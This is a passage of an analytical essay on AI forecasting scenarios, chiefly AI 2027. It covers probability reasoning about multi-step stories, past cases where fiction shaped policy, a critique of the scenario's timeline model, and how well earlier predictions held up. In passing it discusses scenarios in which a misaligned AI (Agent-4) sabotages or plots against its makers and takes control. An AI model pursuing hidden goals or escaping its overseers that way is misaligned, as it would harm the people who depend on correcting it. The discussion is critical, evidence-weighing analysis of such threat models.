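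One of Yudkowsky's examples is close to the plot of *AI 2027*. In the version reprinted on the site Read the Sequences, someone describes a descent into nanotechnological war that begins when China refuses to abide by an international agreement and an arms race follows. Yudkowsky asks, "how do you know it will be China?" Kokotajlo's team could answer that question fairly well, since China had the strongest AI companies outside America. If a reader gives China an 85 percent chance of being the main rival, that detail adds only about a quarter of a bit of improbability to the story. A theft in one particular month might add four or five bits. Counting a story's details is therefore too crude a measure of its improbability, because a few details can account for most of it.

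In another essay that year, Yudkowsky described what he called the logical fallacy of generalizing from fictional evidence. More than half the time he brought up advanced AI, the first response was a comparison to *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Isaac Asimov's robots. Nobody believed these stories were true, but people used them as if they were historical cases, asking whether AI would turn out like that.

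Yudkowsky had two main objections to arguing from fiction. The first was that a story can't express uncertainty, because its author has to say which weapon the hero is carrying. He illustrated this with a parody in which the hero has a 30 percent chance of carrying a titanium sword and a 20 percent chance of carrying an iron crowbar. His second objection was that a famous story narrows the discussion too early. Someone who asks whether AIs will put people into capsules has picked one very specific possibility among an enormous number, without enough evidence to single it out. The discussion then turns to robot armies and who would win, and people ignore other ways of building an AI.

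Yudkowsky admits that he made the mistake himself. Someone pointed out that a character with advanced technology in a Vernor Vinge novel didn't seem very powerful, and Yudkowsky protested that the man had lost most of his hardware. He then realized that he was using facts about a fictional character to defend a conclusion about the real future.

*AI 2027* partly addresses the complaint about uncertainty, since its supplements give ranges and probabilities that the narrative leaves out. It addresses the other complaint less well, because many later arguments about AI, including arguments by people who reject the scenario, start from OpenBrain and its Chinese rival.

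Yudkowsky, who gave these warnings, founded LessWrong, where Iceman shared his draft and Gwern discussed the Clippy story. He still uses stories himself. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a critique of his views, objects that one of the three parts of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his 2025 book with Nate Soares, is a story about a fictional AI called Sable. Including the story is consistent with his essays if it only illustrates arguments made elsewhere in the book, but the critique says those arguments are vague and also rely on parables and analogies.

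One commenter on *Burdensome Details* reasonably objected that people seldom tell a detailed story to claim that exactly those events will happen. They mean that something similar will, and *Frankenstein* explains the danger of reckless experiments better than a general statement would. The commenter added that some readers will still mistake the invented details for the claim.

The other objection was that the forecasters in the Istanbul experiment who read about Poland may have learned something. They might not have thought of an invasion before and, once they had, rightly saw it as a real possibility. In that case their higher estimate may be the better one, and the group that didn't think of Poland made the mistake. Somebody replied that the forecasters as a whole were still wrong, since at least one of the two estimates must be off. But the objection matters for AI scenarios, because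 it means that a reader whose estimate rises after reading a story hasn't necessarily been misled.

### Ten steps at 80 percent

A common objection to *AI 2027* is that too many things have to happen. AI must learn to code better than any human, and this must greatly speed up research. China must keep close behind. Training must produce an AI with the wrong goals, the company must miss or dismiss the signs, and the officials must vote to carry on. The AI must then be able to outmanoeuvre two governments. Gary Marcus made a version of this point when he said that the ending depends on much more than coding.

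Suppose there are ten such steps, each with a generous 80 percent chance, and that they are independent, so that one step's success or failure tells us nothing about the others. The chance of all ten is

0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.107,

or about 11 percent. A reader who found every chapter quite likely should still bet heavily against the book.

The weak point is the assumption that the steps are independent. Many of them depend on the same facts, such as whether current methods can produce an AI that does research well. Fast progress, worried governments and determined spies all become more likely if they can, and most of the plot won't happen if they can't.

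Suppose there is an even chance that we live in a favourable world, where each step has a 98 percent chance, or an unfavourable one, where each has 62 percent. Each step still has an 80 percent chance on average. But the chance of all ten is now

½ × 0.98¹⁰ + ½ × 0.62¹⁰ ≈ 0.409 + 0.004 ≈ 0.41.

The story has gone from 11 percent to 41 percent although no single step has become any likelier.

This happens because each success is evidence that we are in the favourable world. The first step has an 80 percent chance of success. If it succeeds, the second step's chance rises to 84 percent. After nine successes, we are almost certainly in the favourable world, and the tenth step has a chance of about 97 percent. A critic who still uses 80 percent for the tenth step ignores the evidence that the first nine successes would provide.

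The calculation gives the scenario's defenders only limited support. Even at 41 percent, the story probably doesn't come true. Nearly all of that figure comes from the assumed even chance of living in the favourable world. With a one in five chance, the result would be about 17 percent. The disagreement is now about the size of that chance instead of ten smaller questions, and it can't be resolved by arithmetic.

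Some steps may also make later ones less likely. China will find it harder to stay only two months behind as OpenBrain's research speeds up, and a committee is less likely to ignore evidence of sabotage when that evidence is clear. If so, the true chance of the whole scenario can be lower than the 11 percent calculated by assuming the steps are independent.

### Multiplying too many stages

The opposite mistake is to break an event into so many stages that it looks impossible. To get to work on time, a person has to wake up, find their keys, catch the train and so on. Multiplying ten such stages at 95 percent each gives about 60 percent, yet plenty of people are on time almost every day. Each stage seems to deserve some doubt, so people lower its probability a little, and together these small reductions make the final estimate too low.

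In August 2015, the forecaster Nate Silver put Donald Trump's chance of winning the Republican nomination at about 2 percent. He listed six stages that Trump would have to survive and gave him an even chance at each, which comes to 0.5⁶, or 1.6 percent. Trump won the nomination. That alone doesn't prove the estimate was bad, since events with a 2 percent chance do sometimes happen. But a candidate strong enough to survive five stages should have much better than even odds at the sixth.

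Yudkowsky later used Silver's estimate as an example of what he called the multiple-stage fallacy. Someone can make almost any claim look improbable by splitting it into many steps and multiplying their probabilities. This includes the claim that AI will turn out safe, which also requires many steps, such as finding a training method that works, getting every leading company to use it and keeping it working as the systems become more capable. If someone applies this method to only one of the two outcomes, that choice mostly determines which one looks less likely.

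### Different routes to the same outcome

A low probability for the story is not a low probability for the danger. China might never steal anything, for example, and a company could still lose control of its AI. An outcome's total probability is the sum over all the separate routes to it:

P(outcome) = P(route 1) + P(route 2) + …

If an outcome can come about by twelve mutually exclusive routes, each with a 3 percent chance, its total chance is 36 percent, even though each route is unlikely. *Burdensome details*, an Alignment Forum text that shares its title with Yudkowsky's essay, says that details we make no claim about "can be summed over". For example, the claim that an AI with the wrong goals will take control by 2035 covers futures with and without a theft, a committee or a company like OpenBrain.

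Tversky and Kahneman warned that scenarios make people neglect the combined probability of many unlikely routes to an outcome. A chain of likely steps feels more probable than an equally probable outcome that could come about in many unlikely ways. Their example was a careful plan, which is easy to imagine succeeding but could fail for any of a hundred small reasons. Readers of *AI 2027* may therefore underestimate the chance of disaster by routes the story leaves out. They may also overestimate the chance that Agent-4's plan would work, because the story follows its steps and can't show every accident that might have spoiled it.

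Adding up the probabilities of separate routes can overstate the total, as it did for Tetlock's experts. Someone who writes ten vivid takeover stories and gives each a 5 percent chance gets a total of 50 percent, though the same person might have said 20 percent if asked about takeover in general. There are also many routes to a future without a catastrophe, including slow progress, strict laws, easy alignment and a small accident that frightens everyone into acting in time. These need probabilities too, and all the routes together have to add up to 100 percent.

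Kokotajlo's team presents *AI 2027* as one likely path among many and accepts that many of its details will probably be wrong. Multiplying the probabilities of all the details together therefore doesn't give the team's estimate of the danger. But the claim that "something like this" will happen could mean almost anything, so the team and its critics need to agree beforehand on what would count. For example, they need to decide whether it would count if the rival were Californian, the AI arrived in 2034 and nobody stole it.

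### Why the likeliest story comes early

Kokotajlo named 2027 as the most likely single year when his median was already 2028. The two are consistent. Suppose an event has a 20 percent chance of arriving in any year, provided that it hasn't arrived before. It has a 20 percent chance of arriving in the first year. Its chance of arriving in the second is 16 percent, because there is an 80 percent chance that it hasn't arrived yet and 0.8 × 0.2 is 0.16. For the third year, the chance is about 13 percent. The first year is the most likely, but the total doesn't pass 50 percent until the fourth. In a more realistic forecast of AI, the yearly chance rises for a while before it falls, which makes the most likely year later. That year can still come before the median, because the wait could last decades if current methods stall.

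The most likely story can also come before the median date. Suppose a company will build a certain AI in mid-2027 if nothing goes wrong. Ten things could go wrong, such as a shortage of chips, a lawsuit or a failed training run. Each has an independent 20 percent chance of happening and would delay the AI by six months. The story with no delays has a probability of 0.8¹⁰, or 11 percent, as before. A story with one particular delay and no others has a probability of 0.2 × 0.8⁹, or 2.7 percent.

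The smooth story is therefore four times as likely as the next most likely stories, and a team that wants to publish its single best guess should choose it. But the chance of at least one delay is 89 percent. The median number of delays is two, so the median date is mid-2028, a year after the story ends. The team could write a more typical story by including two of the delays, which would put the ending on the median date. But the probability of any particular pair is only about 0.7 percent, and readers would reasonably ask why the team had picked those two.

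## How officials, markets and the public have responded to such stories

A story about the future may attract readers, draw attention to its subject, change what people believe about it, or lead them to act. It can have one of these effects without the others. A minister might read about the theft of an AI model, follow the news on AI security for a month and still think a theft unlikely. A trader might sell shares because of a story she considers nonsense, if she expects other traders to believe it. Each effect needs its own evidence. View counts show roughly how many people a story reached, but researchers need to survey readers before and after to find out whether it changed their minds.

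### *WarGames* and the 1984 directive

In the film *WarGames*, a teenager breaks into the computer of the North American air defence command and nearly starts a nuclear war. President Reagan watched it at Camp David on 4 June 1983, the day after it opened. *'WarGames' and Cybersecurity's Debt to a Hollywood Hack* (Kaplan, 2016) draws on interviews and Reagan Library documents to reconstruct what happened next. The next Wednesday, at a meeting about nuclear arms talks, Reagan put down his notes and described the plot to his advisers and 16 members of Congress. He then asked General John Vessey, the country's top military officer, whether it could really happen. Vessey returned a week later and told him "the problem is much worse than you think." Fifteen months of studies and memos followed, and in September 1984 Reagan signed NSDD-145, a classified directive on computer security.

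Kaplan's account is good evidence that the film led to action, because it records a dated question, an answer and a resulting document. The film brought the risk to the attention of somebody who could act on it, but the knowledge behind the directive came from specialists. Willis Ware, an engineer at RAND, had warned in 1967, sixteen years before the film, that people could break into shared computer networks. When the screenwriters worried that their plot was implausible, they consulted Ware, who told them that some officers left a way in so that they could work from home at weekends. The directive's main author, Donald Latham, was a friend of Ware's and knew that American spies had long been breaking into Soviet and Chinese computer systems.

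The directive, the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984), opens with advances in microelectronics. This is weak evidence about the film's influence either way, since officials would be unlikely to cite a Hollywood thriller. Other retellings add little support, since New America's *How Sci-Fi Like 'WarGames' Led to Real Policy During the Reagan Administration* draws on Kaplan's book and the Modern War Institute at West Point summarizes a talk he gave.

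The policy put the National Security Agency, a spy agency barred from spying on Americans, in charge of securing private computers as well as the government's. Congress passed a law to override it. The film had helped to get computer security onto the president's agenda, but it did not deal with which agency should be responsible.

### *The Cobra Event* and biodefence

Richard Preston's 1997 thriller *The Cobra Event* is about a scientist who releases an engineered virus in New York. Crowley's *Germs*, a review of a book on biological weapons, reports that a molecular biologist urged President Clinton to read the novel that year, and that it "badly spooked" him. The terrorism scholar Martha Crenshaw, quoted in Time, writes that Clinton met scientists and Cabinet members in April 1998 "as a result of having read" it. That November, MIT Technology Review's *Science-Fiction Policy* (1998) complained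 that the government would spend hundreds of millions of dollars in an exaggerated response to science fiction. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Bad Medicine for Biological Terror* (2000) dates the administration's emphasis on biodefence from when the novel joined the president's reading list.

Clinton gave the novel a smaller role. In The American Presidency Project's *Interview With Judith Miller and William J. Broad* (1999), two *New York Times* reporters ask him how he became interested in the subject. He lists the bombings of the World Trade Center, Oklahoma City and American embassies in Africa, the attack on the Tokyo subway, and the old Soviet weapons programmes before he mentions fiction. He says Preston's book interested him especially because of its sources, "which seemed fairly credible to me." He also recalls an aide joking that he had started talking about such threats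 six years earlier, which would be well before the novel came out.

This doesn't settle how much the book mattered, since a president asking Congress for money has good reason to mention real attacks before a thriller. In one passage that does sound like the plot, Clinton imagines a terrorist who hires "a genius scientist" to alter anthrax so that no known treatment works. Somebody did attack Americans with anthrax in 2001, but sent it through the post. The novel may have helped direct money towards a real danger while making an exotic version of it seem more typical than it was.

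### *The Day After* and the surveys

*The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas and Missouri, offers much better evidence of how the public responded. An estimated 100 million people watched ABC's broadcast on 20 November 1983 (Overpeck 2012, *‘Remember! It’s Only a Movie!’*). Supporters of a freeze on nuclear weapons organized viewing parties because they hoped the film would win people over, and conservatives feared that it would. The controversy began weeks before the broadcast, so researchers had time to prepare surveys.

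Fiske (1986), in *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War*, reviewed dozens of studies of the film *The Day After*. Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, reported on a survey in which the same people answered questions two weeks before the broadcast and again afterwards. The two papers' findings agree on several of the film's effects but differ on two.

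| What the researchers measured | Fiske | Schofield and Pavelchak |
|---|---|---|
| Attention to nuclear war | Rose, then faded after several weeks | Rose |
| Expected chance of surviving a nuclear war | Fell | Fell |
| Expected likelihood of a nuclear war | No real change | Changed |
| Belief that one's own political action can help | No real change | Fell |
| Intention to act | Rose, mainly to seek information | Rose |

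The film did not change which policies people wanted. Fiske cites fourteen reports on this point, based on surveys taken minutes to months after the broadcast, and none found an effect. The film had little room to increase support for a nuclear freeze, since 77 percent of Americans already favoured one if both sides took part. But views on defence spending didn't change either, and lack of room is a less likely explanation there.

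For *Before and after the day after*, Crossen, Smith and colleagues (1986) telephoned random national samples on the evening the film aired, both before and after the broadcast. The one surprising change they found was a rise in support for Reagan, whose policies the film's critics had expected it to undermine. But his secretary of state, George Shultz, had appeared on ABC straight after the broadcast and presented the film's message as the basis of American policy, so some of the people interviewed later may have been responding to him.

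People who hadn't watched the film also thought more about nuclear war afterwards. The publicity had reached them too, so the effect of the story itself is hard to isolate. Comparing viewers with non-viewers would leave out most of the publicity's effect, while comparing everybody before and after would include it along with the effect of any other news that month. The same difficulty would arise with an AI scenario that millions of people know only from headlines.

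There is less evidence about what viewers did. ABC reported about 1,000 calls, roughly one for every 100,000 viewers. Overpeck writes that the White House received so many calls that its operators needed a day to count them, but Fiske found no flood of calls to the White House or anywhere else. People did contact anti-nuclear groups, mostly to ask for information.

Public opinion of the United Nations also barely changed after the ABC series *Amerika* aired in 1987. The series shows Soviet troops occupying the United States under a UN flag, and the UN's secretary-general objected to it. The Ethics and Public Policy Center (1987) reports that 49 percent of people surveyed before the series thought the UN was doing a good job, as did 50 percent of those questioned again afterwards.

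Reagan saw *The Day After* about a month before it aired. Craig (2023) credits the film and its aftermath with helping to turn him towards a less confrontational policy and making the world safer for a time. Reagan wrote in his diary that the film left him "greatly depressed." But in the same entry, which Mental Floss quotes at greater length, he also wrote that America must "do all we can to have a deterrent." He went ahead with new missiles in Europe, and Overpeck finds no immediate effect on his foreign policy. Reagan also had other reasons to worry about war that autumn, when the Soviet Union shot down a Korean airliner and nearly mistook a NATO exercise for an attack.

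### Films and scenarios about AI

*AI 2027* has reached a large audience. By 2026, supporters put its readership in the millions. The careers charity 80,000 Hours released a half-hour video version in July 2025, which drew several million views. Neither figure measures how many people read or watched as far as the committee's vote.

The scenario also drew attention from the press and Vice President Vance, who said he had read it. Its effect on beliefs is harder to show. The columnist whose article on the launch appeared in The Star already expected powerful AI soon. He thought the exercise was worth doing but remained unconvinced that an AI with superhuman coding skills would automatically acquire the other abilities it needed. Some readers wrote their own scenarios and predictions, but nobody seems to have traced a government decision to *AI 2027* as Kaplan traced NSDD-145 to *WarGames*.

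Campaigners made the short film *Slaughterbots* (2017) to influence governments. In it, swarms of tiny drones use face recognition to hunt down students and politicians. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with dangerous technologies, produced it with the AI researcher Stuart Russell. They showed it in Geneva that November, during a United Nations meeting on autonomous weapons. The film gave the campaign a memorable image and a large online audience, but governments had been discussing such weapons there since 2014 and had agreed in 2016 to hold the meeting. Eight years after the showing, there was still no treaty banning autonomous weapons.

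The evidence that fiction affected President Biden's view of AI is a single remark by his aide Bruce Reed. In October 2023, the Associated Press reported that the two had watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One*, whose villain is a rogue AI, at Camp David. Reed said that if Biden hadn't already been concerned about AI, he "saw plenty more to worry about." Biden signed a long executive order on AI the same month, but the White House had called in the heads of leading AI companies in May, two months before the film came out. Reed's remark is evidence, at most, that the film added to Biden's worry, and Reed may have been half joking.

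### The Citrini scenario and the stock market

On Sunday, 22 February 2026, the investment research firm Citrini Research published *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, a fictional memo dated June 2028. Its preface calls it "a scenario, not a prediction" and denies that it is "AI doomer fan-fiction." The story involves no misaligned AI. *‘Ghost GDP,’ a white-collar recession, and the death of friction* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a plot in which AI works so well that companies lay off office workers, who then spend less. Companies facing weaker sales cut costs by buying more AI, which leads to more layoffs. By June 2028, American unemployment is 10.2 percent and share prices have fallen 38 percent from their peak.

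ForkLog, a cryptocurrency news site, soon counted 24.4 million views of the scenario on X. Earlier that month, an essay in which the AI executive Matt Shumer directly told office workers to be afraid had reached 85 million views, according to Fortune (2026). So a piece can spread widely without a plot, although a view on X may only mean that somebody scrolled past.

On the Monday after Citrini's post, the S&P 500 index of large American companies fell 1.04 percent. Software shares fell 3.82 percent and IBM 13.15 percent. The market commentator DePorre (2026) called the scenario the primary reason for the selling, while Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that this might be the first market dip "partly caused by a self-published work of fiction."

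The losses had other possible causes. The Supreme Court had struck down many of President Trump's tariffs on the Friday before, and over the weekend he had announced new ones at 15 percent. Edwards (2026), in *With his tariff plan in tatters*, blames both the tariffs and the scenario. The Associated Press report of the day, *Stocks drop after Trump ramps up new tariffs* (Choe, 2026), doesn't mention Citrini. It attributes the losses to tariffs and to fears of competition from AI, including a new Anthropic tool that looks for security flaws in code. The cybersecurity company CrowdStrike lost 9.8 percent.

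A rough calculation can separate the general fall from the fall in software. If software shares normally moved in step with the market, whatever hit the whole market would account for 1.04 points of their loss, leaving

3.82 − 1.04 = 2.78 points

to explain. Citrini's scenario could be responsible for some of that, but so could Anthropic's tool. Investors were also nervous about AI before Citrini published anything. On 12 February the S&P 500 fell 1.6 percent, a larger drop, as investors sold companies that might lose out to AI, according to Choe (2026), in *AI displacement trade rocks stocks again*. A better test would take companies that the scenario names as victims, such as DoorDash and Mastercard, and compare them with similar companies that it leaves out.

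Even if the scenario did cause selling, the sellers needn't have believed it. Some may have sold because they expected talk about the memo to push prices down. The *Financial Times*, which Edwards quotes, wrote that blog posts now move share prices, or at least that "people think that they do." That belief can itself move prices when traders act on it.

The scenario also drew a detailed reply within four days. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*, reports that the trading firm Citadel Securities pointed to an 11 percent rise in job postings for software engineers over the year. Citadel also argued that replacing office workers on this scale would take vastly more computing power, which would push up the price of computing until people were cheaper than machines for some tasks, slowing the supposedly unstoppable spiral. Citrini had explained its chain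 of causes clearly enough for an opponent to dispute one step. Job postings in early 2026 are weak evidence about 2028, however, and critics of Citadel's optimism noted that wages in industrializing Britain had stagnated for decades while output grew.

### Whether leaders act on stories they already agree with

Leaders may simply act on stories that support what they already think. Clinton was worried about terrorism before he read Preston, and Biden's staff were working on AI before he saw the film. Reagan saw *The Day After* as support for the case for deterrence he had been making for years. Many ordinary viewers also kept to their existing views. A television news programme followed two families who disagreed about disarmament. The Levys, who favoured deterrence, called *The Day After* propaganda, while the Bartons, who wanted a freeze, called it a slap in the face for complacent people.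 Both families thought the film opposed deterrence, and neither changed its mind.

*WarGames* is harder to explain this way. Nothing in Kaplan's account suggests that Reagan had thought much about computer break-ins before he saw the film. Ware and Latham already agreed with it, but they couldn't set national policy on their own.

It is also easy to pick out cases where a film seems to have influenced policy. The Reagans watched several hundred films during his presidency, so some would have come shortly before a related decision by chance, and people retell the stories of the few that seem connected to a policy. The documents about Vessey's answer make coincidence an unlikely explanation for NSDD-145, but nobody has produced a comparable record linking *The Day After* to Reagan's later arms control.

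A story can affect what leaders do even when it only confirms their views. Fiske argues that when an issue is on people's minds, they hold their existing opinions more strongly and are more likely to act on them. A president who is mildly worried about germ weapons, among many other concerns, might do nothing until a novel makes them a higher priority. The same process could work against an author's intentions. An official who already believes that America must beat China might finish *AI 2027* and want to develop AI faster.

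Leaders can limit this problem by asking an expert, as Reagan did. Vessey needed only a week to answer because the weakness in military computers already existed. An official who asked the same question about *AI 2027* could get a fairly firm answer on whether spies could copy a company's model, but experts would disagree about whether a future Agent-4 would plot against its makers.

### Stories in training data

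Some people object that stories about hostile AI could help to produce it, because companies train language models on huge amounts of text that includes such stories. Gwern wrote a story based on this idea, in which an AI reads about Clippy and concludes that it may be Clippy. The worry is plausible because a model learns from its training text how an AI character usually behaves when somebody threatens to shut it down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that stories can influence a model's behaviour, though in the helpful direction. Older versions of Anthropic's Claude misbehaved less after training on stories about AIs behaving well, and also after training on documents about the principles that Anthropic wants Claude to follow. But the experiment doesn't show that *AI 2027* makes models worse, because deliberately training a model on chosen stories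 gives them far more weight than a few published scenarios would have among all the other training data. If stories about hostile AI do have an effect, companies could filter them out or add better ones, which would be easier than persuading novelists and forecasters to stop writing about the danger.

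## What in a scenario can count as evidence

Writing a scenario can change its author's mind. She may believe that AI will soon do most office work and also that politics will go on much as before, and not notice any conflict until she has to write the chapter in which millions of voters lose their jobs. If she can't think of a believable response from them that leaves politics much the same, she has learned that one of her beliefs probably needs to change.

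Kokotajlo wrote *What 2026 Looks Like* for the *Vignettes Workshop*, a two-day online event run in June 2021 by AI Impacts, a research group on the future of AI. Participants did not need literary talent or realistic views. They could draft something and improve it, or just criticize other people's drafts. One purpose of the group's *AI Vignettes Project* (2021) was to check that abstract views have "plausible concrete instantiations", meaning that somebody can describe at least one believable way for them to come true. The group wanted to check hopeful views as well as stories of extinction.

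Kokotajlo wrote a history of 2022, then took it as given and wrote 2023, and so on. He argued that most authors start from an ending and arrange events to reach it, whereas real events aren't arranged to reach one. He said the work made it "painfully obvious how little I know about the future." At several points he kept an event he found implausible because he could think of nothing better. He doesn't mark those points, although a reader would want to know where they are.

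Writing also led him to questions he had not thought to ask. In the Asterisk interview *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (2026), he says he didn't wonder what chatbots would say about their own feelings until he reached the part of the story where huge numbers of people talk to them. He adds that writing out a possibility in full can make it seem more plausible than he expected, or less plausible when "you can't fix the plot holes."

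An author's failure to write a consistent story is only weak evidence that none exists. Kokotajlo quotes the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, who wanted someone to write a plausible path to very powerful AI because the only one he could write himself was a "ridiculously fast takeoff" (a sudden jump from roughly human ability to far beyond it). Slower paths may be inconsistent, but they also take more economics and politics to describe, so they would be harder to write even if they were more likely.

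A scenario can also expose conflicts in its readers' beliefs. Kokotajlo's unfinished chapter for 2027 had AI taking over. He later noticed that people who thought advanced AI was more than twenty years away had found the published part about right. He thought anyone living through those events should conclude that a takeover was close, and he asked such readers to name an ability that AI would still lack at the end of 2026 in the scenario. The challenge is fair even if none of the events happen, because it concerns what they would imply.

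### Whether a story can show more than possibility

Philosophers have had a similar argument about novels. Jerome Stolnitz held in 1992 that the truths people take from literature are trivial. *Pride and Prejudice* may teach that pride and prejudice can keep two attractive people apart, but readers knew that already, and an invented couple is no evidence for it. Noël Carroll replied that philosophers' thought experiments are also invented, yet they teach people something about the principles they hold. Gregory Currie is more sceptical. A thought experiment is usually short and has little detail, so other people can change one feature and see whether the conclusion still holds. A novel's detail makes this harder, and a skilled author can make a false view of people feel true.

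Carroll's defence applies to the drunken consent in *Friendship Is Optimal*, because readers can supply the evidence from their own understanding of consent. It doesn't extend to claims about how quickly AI will speed up research, because readers have no experience of that, and being able to imagine a scene easily is little evidence that its pace is realistic.

Imagining an event doesn't establish even that it is possible, because people can picture machines at work whether or not physics allows them. In the comments under *What 2026 Looks Like*, Kokotajlo said he had expected the story to continue to swarms of solar collectors around the Sun by about 2029. Readers then had to rely on calculations when they argued over whether a published plan for taking Mercury apart with solar power would break the second law of thermodynamics.

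A story supports a claim about the world when it contains evidence that would be just as good outside the story. It can also gain support after publication, if many of the events it describes then happen. That is a reason to take the author's next predictions more seriously, though less so if they are of a different kind.

### Four kinds of claim in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* describes itself as "informed by trend extrapolations, wargames, expert feedback, experience at OpenAI, and previous forecasting successes." Its claims need different kinds of support.

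| Kind of claim | Example from the scenario or its supplements | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Measured trend | The length of coding tasks that AI can complete doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025 | Repeat the measurement |
| Model output | Even odds of a superhuman coder by August 2027, with Lifland's settings | Examine the equations, the settings and the code |
| Judgement | OpenBrain's rivals are three to nine months behind | Look at the forecaster's record, then wait |
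| Invention | The committee votes 6–4 | Nobody can; ask how much of the plot needs it |

One number often combines several of these. The trend in the table comes from METR, a research group that tests AI systems. An AI has an 80 percent time horizon of one hour if it succeeds 80 percent of the time at tasks that take a person an hour. A superhuman coder is an AI that can do all the coding of a company's best engineer, much faster and more cheaply. To predict from the trend when one will arrive, forecasters have to decide what time horizon it would have. Lifland chose ten years, and his fellow forecaster Nikola Jurkovic chose a month and a half.

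Ten years is 80 times as long as a month and a half, or about 6.3 doublings. At one doubling every seven months, these two judgements are about 44 months apart. Both men were extending the same measurements, so most of the difference in their dates would come from a choice that METR's data can't settle.

The published model of dates also influenced the story less than many readers assumed. Kokotajlo has explained that the team first chose 2027 because it was then his own median, and that the model came later and served mainly as a check. Lifland thinks the team spent about 5 percent as much effort on the model as on the scenario. Other supplements mattered more. For instance, the team used the estimates of computing power directly in the plot. Someone who refutes the model of dates therefore removes a check on the story but has yet to address the judgement that produced the date.

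### titotal's critique of the model

In 2025, a computational physicist who writes as titotal went through the model's code and published *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. The critique focuses mainly on a curve that the forecasters gave about 40 percent of the probability in the simpler of their two methods.

The curve starts with a time horizon of 15 minutes. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, and each later one takes 10 percent less time than the one before. The time needed for *n* doublings is then

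4.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / (1 − 0.9) = 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months.

This never exceeds 45 months, however large *n* is, so the time horizon becomes infinite in under four years. Going from 15 minutes to ten years of working time, or about 20,000 hours, takes some 16 doublings and about 37 months. On this curve, the date AI reaches that horizon hardly depends on what it could do in 2025. If it could manage only tasks lasting 15 billionths of a second then, it would need 36 more doublings, but these would add just eight months.

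A Reddit user ran the team's own program, which mixes several curves, with the absurd starting point. The most likely arrival date was still mid-2026, although the median moved to 2035.

titotal also fitted two different curves to METR's measurements, of which there were only 11. They matched the past about equally well. One had the time horizon reaching infinity by 2030, and the other had it at a few months. A further graph shows six curves, each with an argument for why it might be right, that put the superhuman coder anywhere from less than a year away to never. titotal endorses none of them.

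The forecasters preferred their more complicated method, which starts from the date when AI will match the best humans on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. Their write-up showed a curve fitted to past RE-Bench scores, but the program instead used dates that the forecasters had entered themselves. Lifland told titotal that the curve had informed those dates, but they were quite different from the ones it gave. Readers thus had good reason to mistake a judgement for the output of a model. The team had also shared a graph of "AI 2027's prediction" that its model had not produced. After checking, Lifland agreed that the graph didn't represent the model.

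The AI Futures Project paid titotal 500 dollars for finding mistakes and replied at length in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*. With Lifland's settings, correcting everything that titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, had found moved the simpler method's median date for a superhuman coder from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55 to about 30 percent. One bug that titotal found accounted for nine months of the change in the median.

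The team still defends an accelerating curve. METR measures a task by how long it takes a person, so an AI that beats people at tasks of every length has an infinite time horizon by definition. If such an AI is ever built, the curve has to reach infinity at some point. The team also argues that going from one-minute to two-minute tasks takes relatively more new skill than going from thousand-year to two-thousand-year tasks. These are reasonable arguments for some accelerating curve, but they don't show that each doubling should take 10 percent less time than the last, the assumption that produces the 45-month limit.

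titotal and the team also disagreed more broadly about what anyone should do with such a model. titotal doesn't mind "shoddy toy models" as an exercise, but objects when people attach them to short stories and others then base life decisions on them. The team answered that people can't avoid making assumptions about when AI will arrive. Someone deciding whether to go to law school has to judge whether lawyers will still have work for some years, and if she ignores AI, she is assuming that it will arrive late. The team thinks a flawed model together with intuition is better than intuition alone.

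The size of the correction supports titotal's caution, since a date that moves by 27 months when two outsiders read the code isn't very reliable. But a 30 percent chance by the end of 2027 would still matter to the law student. She could reasonably plan for both early and late arrival without trusting any particular month.

### How the 2021 story did

Enough time has passed to check predictions in *What 2026 Looks Like* against events. In *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025), Jonny Spicer judged 35 of its predictions for 2022 to 2024 and found 19 completely right, 9 partly right or ambiguous, and 7 wrong. The predictions were less accurate for later years. Seven of the nine for 2022 were completely right, as were five of the ten for 2023 and seven of the sixteen for 2024.

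Spicer was particularly impressed by Kokotajlo's estimate of the computing power used in the largest training run of 2024. Kokotajlo's worst misses included his predictions that excitement about AI would fade in 2024 and that the chip shortage would ease. His technical predictions were generally more accurate than his predictions about society. Spicer spent only about an hour on the grading and changed several scores after hearing from Lifland, who was working with Kokotajlo by then. Another grader might well reach a different total, though it probably wouldn't be bad.

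Scott Alexander introduced Kokotajlo's story on Astral Codex Ten with the line "He got it all right", then immediately listed exceptions. One was the prediction of a flood of AI propaganda, in which the internet would split into territories with their own censors and chatbots, including one that Mormons built for conservative Christians. Kokotajlo told Asterisk that he had basically missed on this, although he thinks the effect of propaganda is hard to measure.

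He was also sometimes right about an outcome but wrong about how it would happen. He expected useful AI assistants by 2026, and they arrived. In his story, companies create them by training language models on games such as Diplomacy, in which players negotiate and betray one another. In reality, companies trained models on mathematics, coding and web research.

The story's record is better than luck would explain, because the story made dozens of claims before ChatGPT existed. But people took an interest in Kokotajlo's story partly because it did well. Nobody seems to have graded the other vignettes from the workshop, so it is hard to say how much credit belongs to the method and how much to him. In 2021, he challenged anyone who held the story's errors against him to produce an equally detailed story from the same year that was more accurate. This is a fair way to compare forecasters, but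 it doesn't show whether the best of them is accurate enough for a government to rely on.

### How *AI 2027* did, and how its authors' dates moved

In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded their own scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They estimated that measurable progress had gone at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, and in July they raised this to about 75 percent. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead, at an annual rate of about 20 billion dollars against a predicted 18 billion. Its valuation reached 500 billion dollars by October 2025, whereas the scenario had a leading company reaching that figure in June. AI was also speeding up AI research less than predicted, and that speedup drives the rest of the plot.

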